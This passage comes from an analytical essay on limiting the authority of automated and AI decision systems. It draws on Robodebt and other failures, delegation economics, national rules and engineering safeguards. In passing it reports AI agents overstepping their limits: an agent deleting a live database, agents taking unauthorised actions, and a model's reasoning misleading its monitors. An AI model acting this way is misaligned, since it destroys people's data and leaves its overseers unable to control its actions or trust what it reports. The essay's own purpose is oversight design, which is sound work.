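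The relevant delay lasts until the errors stop, which can be long after somebody first notices them. Lawyers had doubts about Robodebt before it began, so measuring only up to the first warning would show no delay.

### What reversibility changes

So far the example has treated all errors as equally harmful. Suppose instead that each error stops someone's payment, and that the agency pays everyone back as soon as it discovers the fault. The faulty program makes 8,000 errors a week. If the fault lasts four weeks, people hit in the first week wait four weeks for their money, those hit in the second wait three, and so on:

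8,000 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 80,000 weeks without payment

If the fault lasts 52 weeks, the same calculation gives about 11 million. The fault lasts 13 times as long but does about 138 times as much harm, because more people are affected and each of them waits longer. Fast detection is therefore especially valuable when people can reverse a decision.

If nobody can reverse the errors, the harm grows only in proportion to the number of people affected, but stopping the fault doesn't help the people already harmed. An agency might reasonably let a program suspend payments but not demolish unsafe houses, even if its error rate were the same for both. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility among the features that should determine how tightly to control an AI agent. It contrasts drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting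 the database. It also lists verifiability, meaning how easily someone can check the result, which affects how soon anyone discovers a fault.

A slow human process can also do permanent harm, even if it never makes a wrong decision. Someone who loses their home while waiting six months for an officer to read their file does not get it back when the officer approves the claim.

### Spreading authority among several systems

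The agency could also limit how much of the country each fault affects. Suppose it divides the country into ten regions of equal size, each with a different program, and the programs fail independently. The expected number of errors stays the same. The chance of at least one fault rises from 5% to 40%, but a fault that lasts all year in one region brings the national total to 50,960 errors instead of 416,000.

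Sah's *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991) makes the same argument about rulers by analogy with investment. If one manager invests all of a society's wealth, the average return is the same as when many equally able managers each invest a share, but the results vary much more. Sah expected this difference to be largest between a dictatorship and a system that spreads authority widely.

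The variation may matter because a society can't recover equally well from every loss. Sah points out that a very bad period can push an economy below a threshold from which it takes many years to recover. Public agencies have thresholds too. If tribunals can hear 60,000 appeals a year, they could correct all 50,960 errors within a year, but would need nearly seven years to correct 416,000.

There are still good reasons to prefer a single system. Ten programs cost more to buy and test than one, and people with identical claims may get different answers in different regions. The benefit of using several programs also depends on them failing independently, which is doubtful because AI models from different companies share many errors.

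An agency could also choose the single program with great care, because so much depends on it. Sah discusses the same idea for officials, with examples from imperial China and the British colonial civil service, which used demanding examinations to select small groups of powerful administrators. Examinations are a better way to select officials than bribery and nepotism. But once people understand an examination, more of them pass because of coaching rather than ability, and the examination changes more slowly than the job. An agency that chooses software by its benchmark scores runs a similar risk, since developers can train a model to do well on the benchmark.

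### Is a second approval worth having?

An institution can have two decision-makers look at the same case instead of dividing cases among several. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses how the arrangement of fallible screeners affects an organisation's overall errors. In what it calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one screener's approval is enough.

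Suppose each screener accepts 90% of good cases and 20% of bad ones, and that their errors are independent. Two screeners both accept a good case with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. They both reject it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so at least one accepts it with probability 99%.

| Rule | Good cases accepted | Bad cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 90% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% |
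| Either may approve | 99% | 36% |

Neither requiring approval from both screeners nor accepting approval from either is safer in general. Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit and 800 of them qualify. Compared with a single screener, requiring both approvals refuses 72 more people who qualify and prevents 32 wrongful payments. Accepting either approval has exactly the opposite effect, approving 72 more people who qualify and making 32 more wrongful payments. So, apart from the cost of the second screener, one of the two rules is always at least as good as a single screener. An agency that thinks a wrongful refusal is at least half as bad as a wrongful payment should accept either approval.

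American health insurers use something close to this rule when they let software approve treatments but leave denials to clinicians. For an accusation of fraud or a military strike, where wrongly going ahead is worse than wrongly holding back, it makes more sense to require approval from both the software and a person.

If both screeners must approve a claim, the second reviews only the 760 claims that the first accepted. If either can approve it, the second reviews only the 240 that the first rejected, so the more generous rule also takes less work here.

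All of this depends on the screeners making different mistakes. If the second makes exactly the same errors as the first, the pair accepts 90% of good cases and 20% of bad ones under either rule, and the second screener adds only delay. Running the same program twice on the same file is little better. A reviewer who copies the program's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently falls in between. If both must approve, every accepted case still has two approvals, but the pair accepts 12% of bad cases instead of the 4% it would accept if the reviewer always judged independently.

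### Limiting a biased decision-maker

Many decisions are about how much to give rather than whether to say yes. Economists have studied these as a problem of delegation, in which someone in charge, called the principal, relies on an agent who knows more but wants something different. Aghion and Tirole modeled who ends up with real control. Bengt Holmström began another line of research in the 1970s, on which decisions the principal should let the agent make.

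Suppose disabled people need between 0 and 10 hours of home care a week, with every amount equally common. An official can see exactly how much each person needs, but the agency can't. The official wants to give everyone 2 hours more than they need. The agency measures its loss by the square of the difference between the hours given and the hours needed, so an error of 4 hours is four times as bad as an error of 2.

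If the agency allows no discretion, its best policy is to give everyone 5 hours, for an average loss of 8.33. If it allows complete discretion, everyone gets 2 hours too many and the loss is 4. The best rule is to let the official choose any amount up to 8 hours, which reduces the loss to 2.93. The official then gives 8 hours to everyone who needs more than 6, which is the right amount on average for that group.

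To put this generally, measure need from 0 to 1 and let b be the official's bias. A cap c takes effect when need is above c − b. The average need among those people is halfway between c − b and 1, and the best cap equals that average:

c = (c − b + 1) ÷ 2, so c = 1 − b

| Official's bias | Best cap | Average loss with the cap | Average loss with full discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 hours | 0.87 | 1 |
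| 2 hours | 8 hours | 2.93 | 4 |
| 3 hours | 7 hours | 5.40 | 9 |
| 4 hours | 6 hours | 7.47 | 16 |
| 5 hours | 5 hours | 8.33 | 25 |

With a bias of 3 hours, full discretion is worse than none, since giving everyone 5 hours results in a loss of only 8.33. Yet an official with a cap is clearly better than no official. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) notes that delegation in this setting is worthwhile only when the bias b is below 1/2, or 5 hours here. With a bias of 5 hours, the official would give everyone the maximum of 5 hours, which the agency could do without an official.

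*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) derives the best rule under much more general conditions and shows that permitting one unbroken range of decisions is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. In other cases the principal may do better by forbidding some decisions in the middle of the range. Ball and Gao give an example in which the agent has to make an effort to learn the facts. An official who knows nothing about a claimant would settle on about 7 hours, the average need plus 2. Forbidding amounts close to 7 rules out that choice, which gives the official more reason to investigate.

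### Why software errors are a different problem

Holmström's official knows the right answer and deliberately gives a different one, but a mediocre AI system often lacks the right answer, so different remedies work.

A program that gives 2 hours too many half the time and 2 hours too few the other half would have an average loss of 4 without limits, the same as the generous official. The 8-hour cap would reduce the loss only to about 3.5, because it does nothing for people who get too little. Adding a minimum of 2 hours would reduce it to 2.93. But the agency could reduce it to 2 without any limits by averaging the program's answer with that of a second such program whose errors are independent. Averaging the answers of two officials who both want to give 2 extra hours would not reduce the loss.

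The agency can also correct a simple program in a way that would fail with a person. If it finds that a program always gives 2 hours too many, it can subtract 2 from every answer. If it did this to the official, the official would start asking for 4 extra hours. A sufficiently capable AI system with its own aims might respond like the official, and Holmström's model would then fit it quite well.

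Caps also limit the size of each error but not the number. The faulty program in the earlier example could make 416,000 mistakes in a year without exceeding a cap. Robodebt's wrongful claims averaged only about A$4,100 each, so a cap on each debt might have stopped few of them. By contrast, a cap suits MCAS well, because a small movement of the stabiliser is harmless but a large one can be fatal.

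### Handing over some decisions and keeping others

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that trusting an AI system with every decision requires far more than trusting it with a particular kind of decision. A person will prefer the system's choice in every possible decision only if its values are almost the same as theirs and they are willing to adopt its expectations as their own. Few AI systems or human advisers meet this standard.

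One of their examples shows how much less a narrow task requires. You have no idea whether it will rain, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $1 if it does. You know a forecaster who always leans the right way but is much too timid, giving a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and 40% when it is impossible. If the ticket costs 50 cents, you would break even on average by deciding yourself. The forecaster would buy it only on days when it rains, making you 25 cents on average. If it costs 90 cents, neither of you would buy it. So you never do worse by letting the forecaster decide, even though you know the forecaster's probabilities are wrong.

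The forecaster would be a bad choice for other decisions. Someone deciding whether to cancel an outdoor wedding because it might rain needs to know whether it rains about 40% of the time when the forecast is 40%.

Herrmann and colleagues also point out that a more capable system has more options than the person it replaces, so it faces different decisions. A company that lets AI negotiate its contracts may end up in faster negotiations with more at stake than its managers ever handled. Evidence that the system did well on the managers' old negotiations would then be of limited use.

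The decision is harder when nobody can verify the system's aims. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses a doctor who gets advice from an AI system that may be trying to help or to do harm. The doctor knows that 25% of patients need a treatment but not which ones. Necessary treatment is worth +1 and unnecessary treatment −1. A hostile system can lie about which patients need treatment, but to escape detection it must still report that 25% of them do.

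The doctor can limit the damage by controlling what information the system gets. If it can only distinguish a particular 1% of patients from the rest, it cannot predict that most of the other 99% need treatment, because that would contradict the known rate of 25%. It can therefore cause unnecessary treatment for at most 1% of patients, and can help at most 1%. Letting it influence more people, up to the 25% who need treatment, increases the possible benefit and harm equally.

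A doctor who cares only about the average result should use the system fully if it is more likely to help than to harm, and otherwise not at all. A partial limit makes sense for someone who could not tolerate the worst outcome. Fudenberg and Liang's worst case, a system that always does as much harm as it can without detection, is too pessimistic for ordinary errors, since even the faulty benefits program is right 60% of the time.

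Partial limits also give the agency time to learn, a benefit this model leaves out. The agency could start by giving the program only 1,000 of the 20,000 weekly decisions. A fault that lasted all year would then cause 20,800 errors instead of 416,000. If there is no fault, officers deciding the other cases would make 19,760 errors that the program would have avoided.

After a year and 52,000 decisions, the agency would know the program's normal error rate quite precisely. It would have learned very little about rare faults, because 19 out of 20 such trials would not contain one. It could learn more by deliberately putting a fault into a test copy that handles old files, and timing how long the staff take to notice it and switch the copy off.

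## How can the authority of AI systems be limited in practice?

Laws can limit what an AI system is allowed to decide, and engineers can limit what it is able to do. Institutions usually need both kinds of limit, because a system may be able to take actions it isn't authorized to take, or may have authority over a decision even if it can't carry it out itself.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government has had rules for its own automated decisions since 2019. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives a department more duties the more harm a decision could do. Before launching a system, the department fills in a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels.

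| Level | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system | Nobody in particular |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The system | Nobody in particular |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | The head of the department |
| IV | Very high; irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

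The directive covers much of the simple software that rules written for AI tend to leave out. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to fixed rules as well as machine learning, and to software that only gives a score or summary to the officer who decides. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having someone sign off on the decision. Calculations that follow a formula in the law are exempt, but Robodebt's averaging probably would not have been, because no law prescribed it and it replaced an officer's judgement. The directive covers about 97 institutions, but not the tax agency or the armed forces, and it excludes national security systems.

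Departments score their own systems, and good safeguards reduce the score by 15%. A system that scores 58% of the possible points would be at level III, but the reduction lowers its score to 49%, which puts it at level II, where a person doesn't have to make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work. If the department has done little more than list them on the questionnaire, it has removed the human decision and gained little protection in return.

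There is little evidence that departments comply. By 2024 they had published only 18 assessments, according to The Conversation, and in 2025 an official told The Canadian Press that the government had no "full and complete list" of its AI uses. The government launched a public register that November. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. That leaves about 57 others, but some internal systems, such as those used in hiring, also need an assessment, so nobody can work out the compliance rate from the register. The paper also found that the register omits how much discretion officials keep, how departments train them and how they deal with uncertain results. An outsider would need these facts to judge whether a person really makes the decision.

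### Europe's rules on automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies as well as governments. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain safeguards. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data, such as those on disability claims.

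Courts have made it harder for institutions to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve every decision unread. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the court considered real authority as well as formal authority. That same year, an Amsterdam appeal court similarly found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers was little more than symbolic.

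National data protection authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaking Article 22. The two rulings show that courts will check whether a nominal reviewer actually reviewed the decision, but they are weak evidence of how often institutions comply, because somebody had to notice the problem and sue. The article may also change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws was still going through the EU legislature.

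The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" uses of AI, including uses in public benefits, credit, hiring and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign this job to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. These are sensible conditions, but the Act sets no minimum review time per case and doesn't require organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

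The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union amended the Act that July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Commission had warned that countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, and that companies lacked the technical standards they needed.

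The EU's AI Act treats older systems more leniently. A bank that starts using a high-risk system before December 2027 has to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply. The Act also excludes software that only applies rules people wrote, so a European scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside it, though the GDPR would still apply.

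### The rules for US agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on how US federal agencies use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, whether or not a person reviews those decisions. The memorandum requires agencies to test each system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. Agencies were given a year to put these safeguards in place, and they must stop using any system that does not comply.

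The main weakness is that each agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, and OMB can replace it without a vote in Congress, as it did with the Biden administration's memorandum. Agencies publish lists of their AI uses, and the Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses at 11 agencies in 2024, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. These lists show which systems exist, but they are poor evidence that appeals against those systems work.

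### Australia after Robodebt

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government consulted on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has since put the Attorney-General in charge of developing one, but by September 2026 it was still consulting.

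Some rules already exist. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who prepare new laws, explains that a computer can make a decision under legislation only if a statute expressly allows it. The statute must make a named office-holder, usually a minister or agency head, ultimately responsible for the decision. Parliamentary committees examine whether the system would exercise discretion, for example by judging whether someone made "reasonable efforts". The government also proposed making it an offence for agencies to withhold reasonable facilities and assistance from the Ombudsman, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*.

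However, Parliament can grant the authority. In August 2026 it changed the law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. According to Feedbagel's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, the bill as proposed expressly allowed automation of decisions involving discretion or evaluative judgement. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, called it baffling to allow this in such a sensitive area "with so few safeguards". Santow is a former human rights commissioner. Weisenberger (2026) wrote in *Robodebt encore?*, a very critical account of the final vote, that the law also removes the right of appeal.

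A right of appeal may not correct an AI system's mistakes. According to an article in The New Daily (2026), when someone challenges a decision by one of the government's new automated assessment tools, the reviewer can only order another assessment, and the system then makes the decision again. If the system misapplied a rule the first time, it will probably make the same mistake again.

The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill in September that would ban the automation of discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). An article on Chaney's website (2026) says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards.

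### Laws for the largest AI developers

California's SB 53, one of the best-known American state laws on AI, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

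New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These laws apply to companies based on the size of their models and revenue, not on the decisions a system is allowed to make. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. MCAS killed 346 people and Robodebt wrongly claimed more than US$1 billion, but the law would cover neither, because neither was built by training a large model. The law also doesn't cover a hospital that gives a frontier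 model control of its drug orders, since the duties fall on the developer. California's separate rule that a clinician must make medical denials is much closer to a limit on authority, because it applies whatever software the insurer uses.

The developer laws address the risk from models that developers use internally, which the other laws mostly miss. California's requires large developers to consider this risk, including the risk that a model escapes their control. This matters if a capable system might take authority nobody gave it. But a published plan can still be a poor one, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests.

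| Rules | What brings a system under them | Main limit | Who enforces them | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A federal decision about a person or business | A person decides at levels III and IV | The Treasury Board | Few published assessments |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision made solely by software | Needs a contract, law or consent | Data protection authorities and courts | Individual rulings |
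| EU AI Act | A listed high-risk use | Needs effective human oversight | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for some systems | None yet; the duties start in December 2027 |
| US memorandum | A high-impact use by a federal agency | Needs testing and appeals, unless waived | The agencies and OMB | Lists of uses |
| Australian law | A decision under federal legislation | Needs express authority in a statute | Courts and tribunals | Framework unfinished |
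| State laws on developers | The size of the model and the company | None on particular decisions | State authorities | Published plans and incident reports |

### What administrative law offers

Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers. Caputo compares AI systems with expert agencies and draws several lessons from American administrative law. The paper is about using AI to help regulate AI, and Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, but the lessons apply fairly well to other decisions.

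Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle", and on questions of major importance it must be explicit about what it is delegating. A benefits program could have a similarly clear purpose, such as approving claims from people who plainly meet the published conditions. A court could then tell whether the program had kept to that purpose. A purpose such as "improving the integrity of payments" would permit almost anything, including Robodebt. Caputo also suggests that AI systems should not decide some matters, or should at least do so only under close human direction. The examples are the military use of autonomous AI and the thresholds at which an AI risk becomes critical.

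Courts often can't judge whether an agency's technical decision was correct, but they can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than plausible ones it thought of afterwards. This check is harder with a language model, which can write a fluent justification for almost any decision. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings or reading its reasoning will eventually give a better guarantee than courts get from human officials. The incident in which Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitors is a good reason not to rely on such tools yet.

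An agency can run a cruder test today. If the program's output gives high income as the reason for refusing a claim, staff can lower the income to below the limit in a copy of the file and run the program on that copy. If the claim is still refused, income was not the whole reason. Staff can't test an official this way, because the official would remember the first file.

American agencies also have to publish most proposed rules and consider the public's comments. Caputo points out that people affected by a rule often know things the agency doesn't. For example, people with irregular work could have told the Australian government that averaging their income would misstate what they earned in each period.

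An appeal usually replaces one decision, while judicial review of a method's legality can stop its use for everyone. Robodebt continued despite hundreds of tribunal rulings and ended only after a challenge in the Federal Court. Appeals and judicial review both depend on someone realising that they have a case. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), which tests Australia's reforms against an imaginary flawed scheme, starts with how citizens would discover that the agency had used automation.

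### Limits that engineers can build

Technical limits can stop an action before it happens, while legal limits usually take effect after someone complains. Most of the evidence for technical limits comes from accidents in ordinary software. These accidents show how a missing limit made things worse, but not how often the same limit prevents harm elsewhere.

**Least privilege** means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Engineers list the actions the task needs, create a credential that allows only those actions, and make it expire when the task ends. Tomašev and colleagues recommend permissions as narrow as reading particular rows of a database. For high-stakes systems, they would grant access only when it is needed, with a person's approval where appropriate. The PocketOS agent used a credential created for managing web addresses to delete a live database. A credential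 restricted to managing web addresses would have blocked the deletion even if the agent attempted it.

Narrow permissions take time to work out, and tasks fail when engineers forget one, so busy engineers tend to grant too much. Narrow permissions also don't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs. For example, an outsider might trick a payment agent into paying the wrong person.

**Spending and rate caps** limit how much a system can do in a given time. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had no automatic control that compared the program's growing total position with the firm's capital limits. A cap would have stopped the program much sooner. Caps do not catch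 a program that makes modest errors at a normal pace, and they can block legitimate work during busy periods.

**Staged rollout** means starting with a small share of cases and expanding only if the results are good. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its Windows customers at once, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. If the update had gone first to 1% of those computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases for these updates. Staging delays the update for most customers, which matters when it is meant to block an attack already under way. A small first stage can also miss a fault that affects only unusual cases.

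**Delayed execution** puts a waiting period between a decision and its effect, so that someone can cancel it. Amazon's cloud service makes customers wait between 7 and 30 days before it deletes an encryption key, because deletion makes any data locked with that key permanently unreadable. A delay is only useful if the right person hears about the decision in time. Under Robodebt, people had time to respond, but many of the letters went to old addresses. Delay can also cause harm when the decision is to pay someone.

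**Automatic halts** stop a system when a measurement crosses a preset limit. The UK AI Security Institute stopped its agents within an hour of an alert in July 2026, but the alert came three days after the unauthorised actions began. An automatic halt can shorten the delay between the first unauthorised action and the alert.

Halts can backfire if people rush to act before they take effect. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that suspended share trading when prices fell 5% and closed the market for the day when they fell 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before the halt. Regulators then abandoned the rule. American exchanges have kept a similar rule with a wider first limit of 7%, which paused trading four times in March 2020.

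**Rollback** means returning to an earlier version of the system and undoing what the faulty one did. Organisations need to rehearse both parts. During the Knight Capital failure, engineers removed the new code from seven servers where it was working properly, which increased the losses. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. For rollback to be dependable, an organisation has to keep old versions and records, store backups where the system can't delete them, and practise restoring them.

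### When agents delegate to other agents

All of these limits are harder to apply when an AI agent can pass work to other agents. Suppose a company's agent A asks agent B to organise a conference, and B hires agent C to book the hotel. The company may have checked A carefully without knowing that C exists.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that each time an AI agent delegates a task, it should pass on fewer permissions than it has. If agent B delegates a hotel booking to agent C, B gives C only the permissions the booking requires, such as permission to pay one hotel. An attacker who takes over C then can't reach anything else. Some agents would also need separate permission to delegate, because an agent that can do a task may not be good at judging which other agents can do it.

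Caps need special care when one AI system delegates to others. If a system that may spend $10,000 a day gives each of 20 helpers the same limit, together they can spend $200,000 a day without any of them breaking a rule. To prevent this, the helpers have to draw on one shared budget.

When A delegates a task to B and B passes it to C, A often can't watch C directly, perhaps because B doesn't want to reveal its suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should monitor C and send A a signed report, and that an outside body should certify B's monitoring. Suppose C gets 10% of its tasks wrong and B notices 80% of those failures. B honestly reports failures in 8% of tasks, but the undetected failures, another 2% of tasks, look like successes to A. A signature proves who wrote the report but not that the report is complete, so A should also inspect some of C's work itself.

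Small misunderstandings can also spread through a long chain of agents. Current models generally carry out a request unless it breaks a clear rule, so each agent may pass on a slightly wrong instruction without questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a request is ambiguous, even if no rule forbids it. They also propose a halt that cancels permissions along the whole chain as soon as one agent behaves suspiciously.

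DeBardeleben adds that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. Using three copies of the same model to propose, approve and audit would formally meet this requirement, but the copies would share many of their errors.

Neither paper tests these proposals in a working market of agents. They would also be expensive. Tomašev and colleagues accept that negotiating and checking a short, low-stakes task could cost more than the task is worth, so they would let such tasks bypass the system. They would give agents with good records more freedom, but an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy work.

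### Designing a benefits agency

A disability-benefits agency could combine these measures by letting its program approve claims automatically, leaving every refusal to a caseworker, and giving the program no power to recover debts. Canada's immigration department does part of this for some visas. Its software can decide that a routine applicant is eligible, but only an officer can refuse anyone.

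Suppose the agency receives 100,000 claims a year and 80,000 of the claimants qualify. The program approves the 60,000 clearest claims and is wrong about 1% of them, so 600 people get a benefit they shouldn't. The other 40,000 claims go to caseworkers, and more than half of those claimants, 20,600, qualify. If the program refused these claims instead of passing them to caseworkers, all 20,600 would be wrongly turned away.

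The agency used to employ 200 caseworkers, who spent about 3.2 hours on each claim. At the same pace, 80 caseworkers can handle the 40,000 doubtful claims. Another 10 or so check a random sample of 100 automatic approvals a week without seeing the program's reasoning. The agency needs about 110 fewer caseworkers, which at $80,000 each saves about $8.8 million a year before the cost of the software.

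The program's mistakes cost money too. If the benefit is $200 a week and a caseworker reviews every approval after a year, 600 wrong approvals cost up to $6.24 million. If the agency recovers none of the money, the arrangement stops saving money when more than about 1.4% of the automatic approvals are wrong. That is a real limitation, but the loss falls on the government, which can absorb a loss far more easily than a disabled person can.

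The program automatically stops approving claims if caseworkers find five or more errors in the weekly sample of 100 files.

| Share of automatic approvals that are wrong | Chance of a halt each week | Average time before a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 0.3% | Between five and six years |
| 3% | 18% | Between five and six weeks |
| 10% | 98% | About a week |

During a halt, existing payments continue and the previous version of the program takes over. If that version is faulty too, about 1,150 more claims a week go to caseworkers who have no time for them, and after four weeks about 4,600 people are waiting. The agency should therefore practise switching to the previous version before a halt is needed.

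The remaining measures fit around this.

| Measure | How the agency applies it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A statute allows automatic approval only, and names the official responsible | New uses need a new law |
| Least privilege | The program can start a payment but can't stop one, change bank details or open the debt records | More work for engineers and clerks |
| Caps | No payment above the legal maximum; no more than 1,500 approvals a week | Some people wait longer in busy weeks |
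| Staged rollout | 5% of claims for three months, then 25%, then all | Savings arrive later |
| Delayed execution | Normal payments start at once; large back payments wait five days | Some claimants wait for money they are owed |
| Rollback | The agency records which version approved each claim, so it can find everyone a fault affected | Storage and rehearsals |

If the program detects a possible overpayment, it can only pass the file to an officer, who has to gather evidence, hear from the person and prove the debt. Recovering money this way is slow, and the agency will collect less of it. Robodebt is strong evidence that the agency should accept these drawbacks.

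If a tribunal finds the program's method unlawful, the agency should have to stop using it in every similar case until it wins an appeal or changes the method. This rule would have ended Robodebt more than two years earlier. But one mistaken ruling could also block a lawful method in all those cases, so the agency would need a fast route to a higher court.

Automatic approval also attracts fraud. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, when states paid claims quickly and often relied on what applicants said about themselves. Criminals who discover what the program approves will submit thousands of similar claims. The caps and random checks limit the loss, but the agency would also need to confirm each person's identity before the program processes the claim. If fraud pushed the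 error rate well above 1.4%, the agency should narrow the range of claims the program can approve.

### Will the limits last?

Limits like these cost money every week, while the disasters they guard against may never happen. A manager who needs to cut spending could make changes that each look small, such as reducing the sample from 100 files to 20, raising the threshold for a halt, or letting the program refuse "obvious" cases. Boeing raised the limit on MCAS in much the same way, for what seemed like a good engineering reason.

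Governments face the same pressure. Australia's May 2026 budget forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years from changes to its disability scheme, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). Most of the savings come from cuts to what the scheme provides rather than from automation, but people who need to save that much are unlikely to favour slow and generous procedures. The EU also postponed its rules on human oversight before they applied.

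Limits on automated systems can last. American exchanges have kept automatic trading halts since the late 1980s, and the redesigned MCAS still has to compare readings from two sensors. In both cases a regulator outside the organisation has to approve any change, and a failure would be obvious. A wrongful refusal of benefits is much harder to see, so the agency's limits need more deliberate protection.

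Parliament could put the main limits in the statute and have an independent auditor, rather than the agency's managers, choose the weekly sample and publish the results. The auditor could also hold the only credential that can restart the program after a halt. This would stop managers from quietly loosening the limits to meet a savings target. A government with a majority could still repeal the limits. Australia's parliament, for example, openly voted for more automation three years after the Royal Commission's report.
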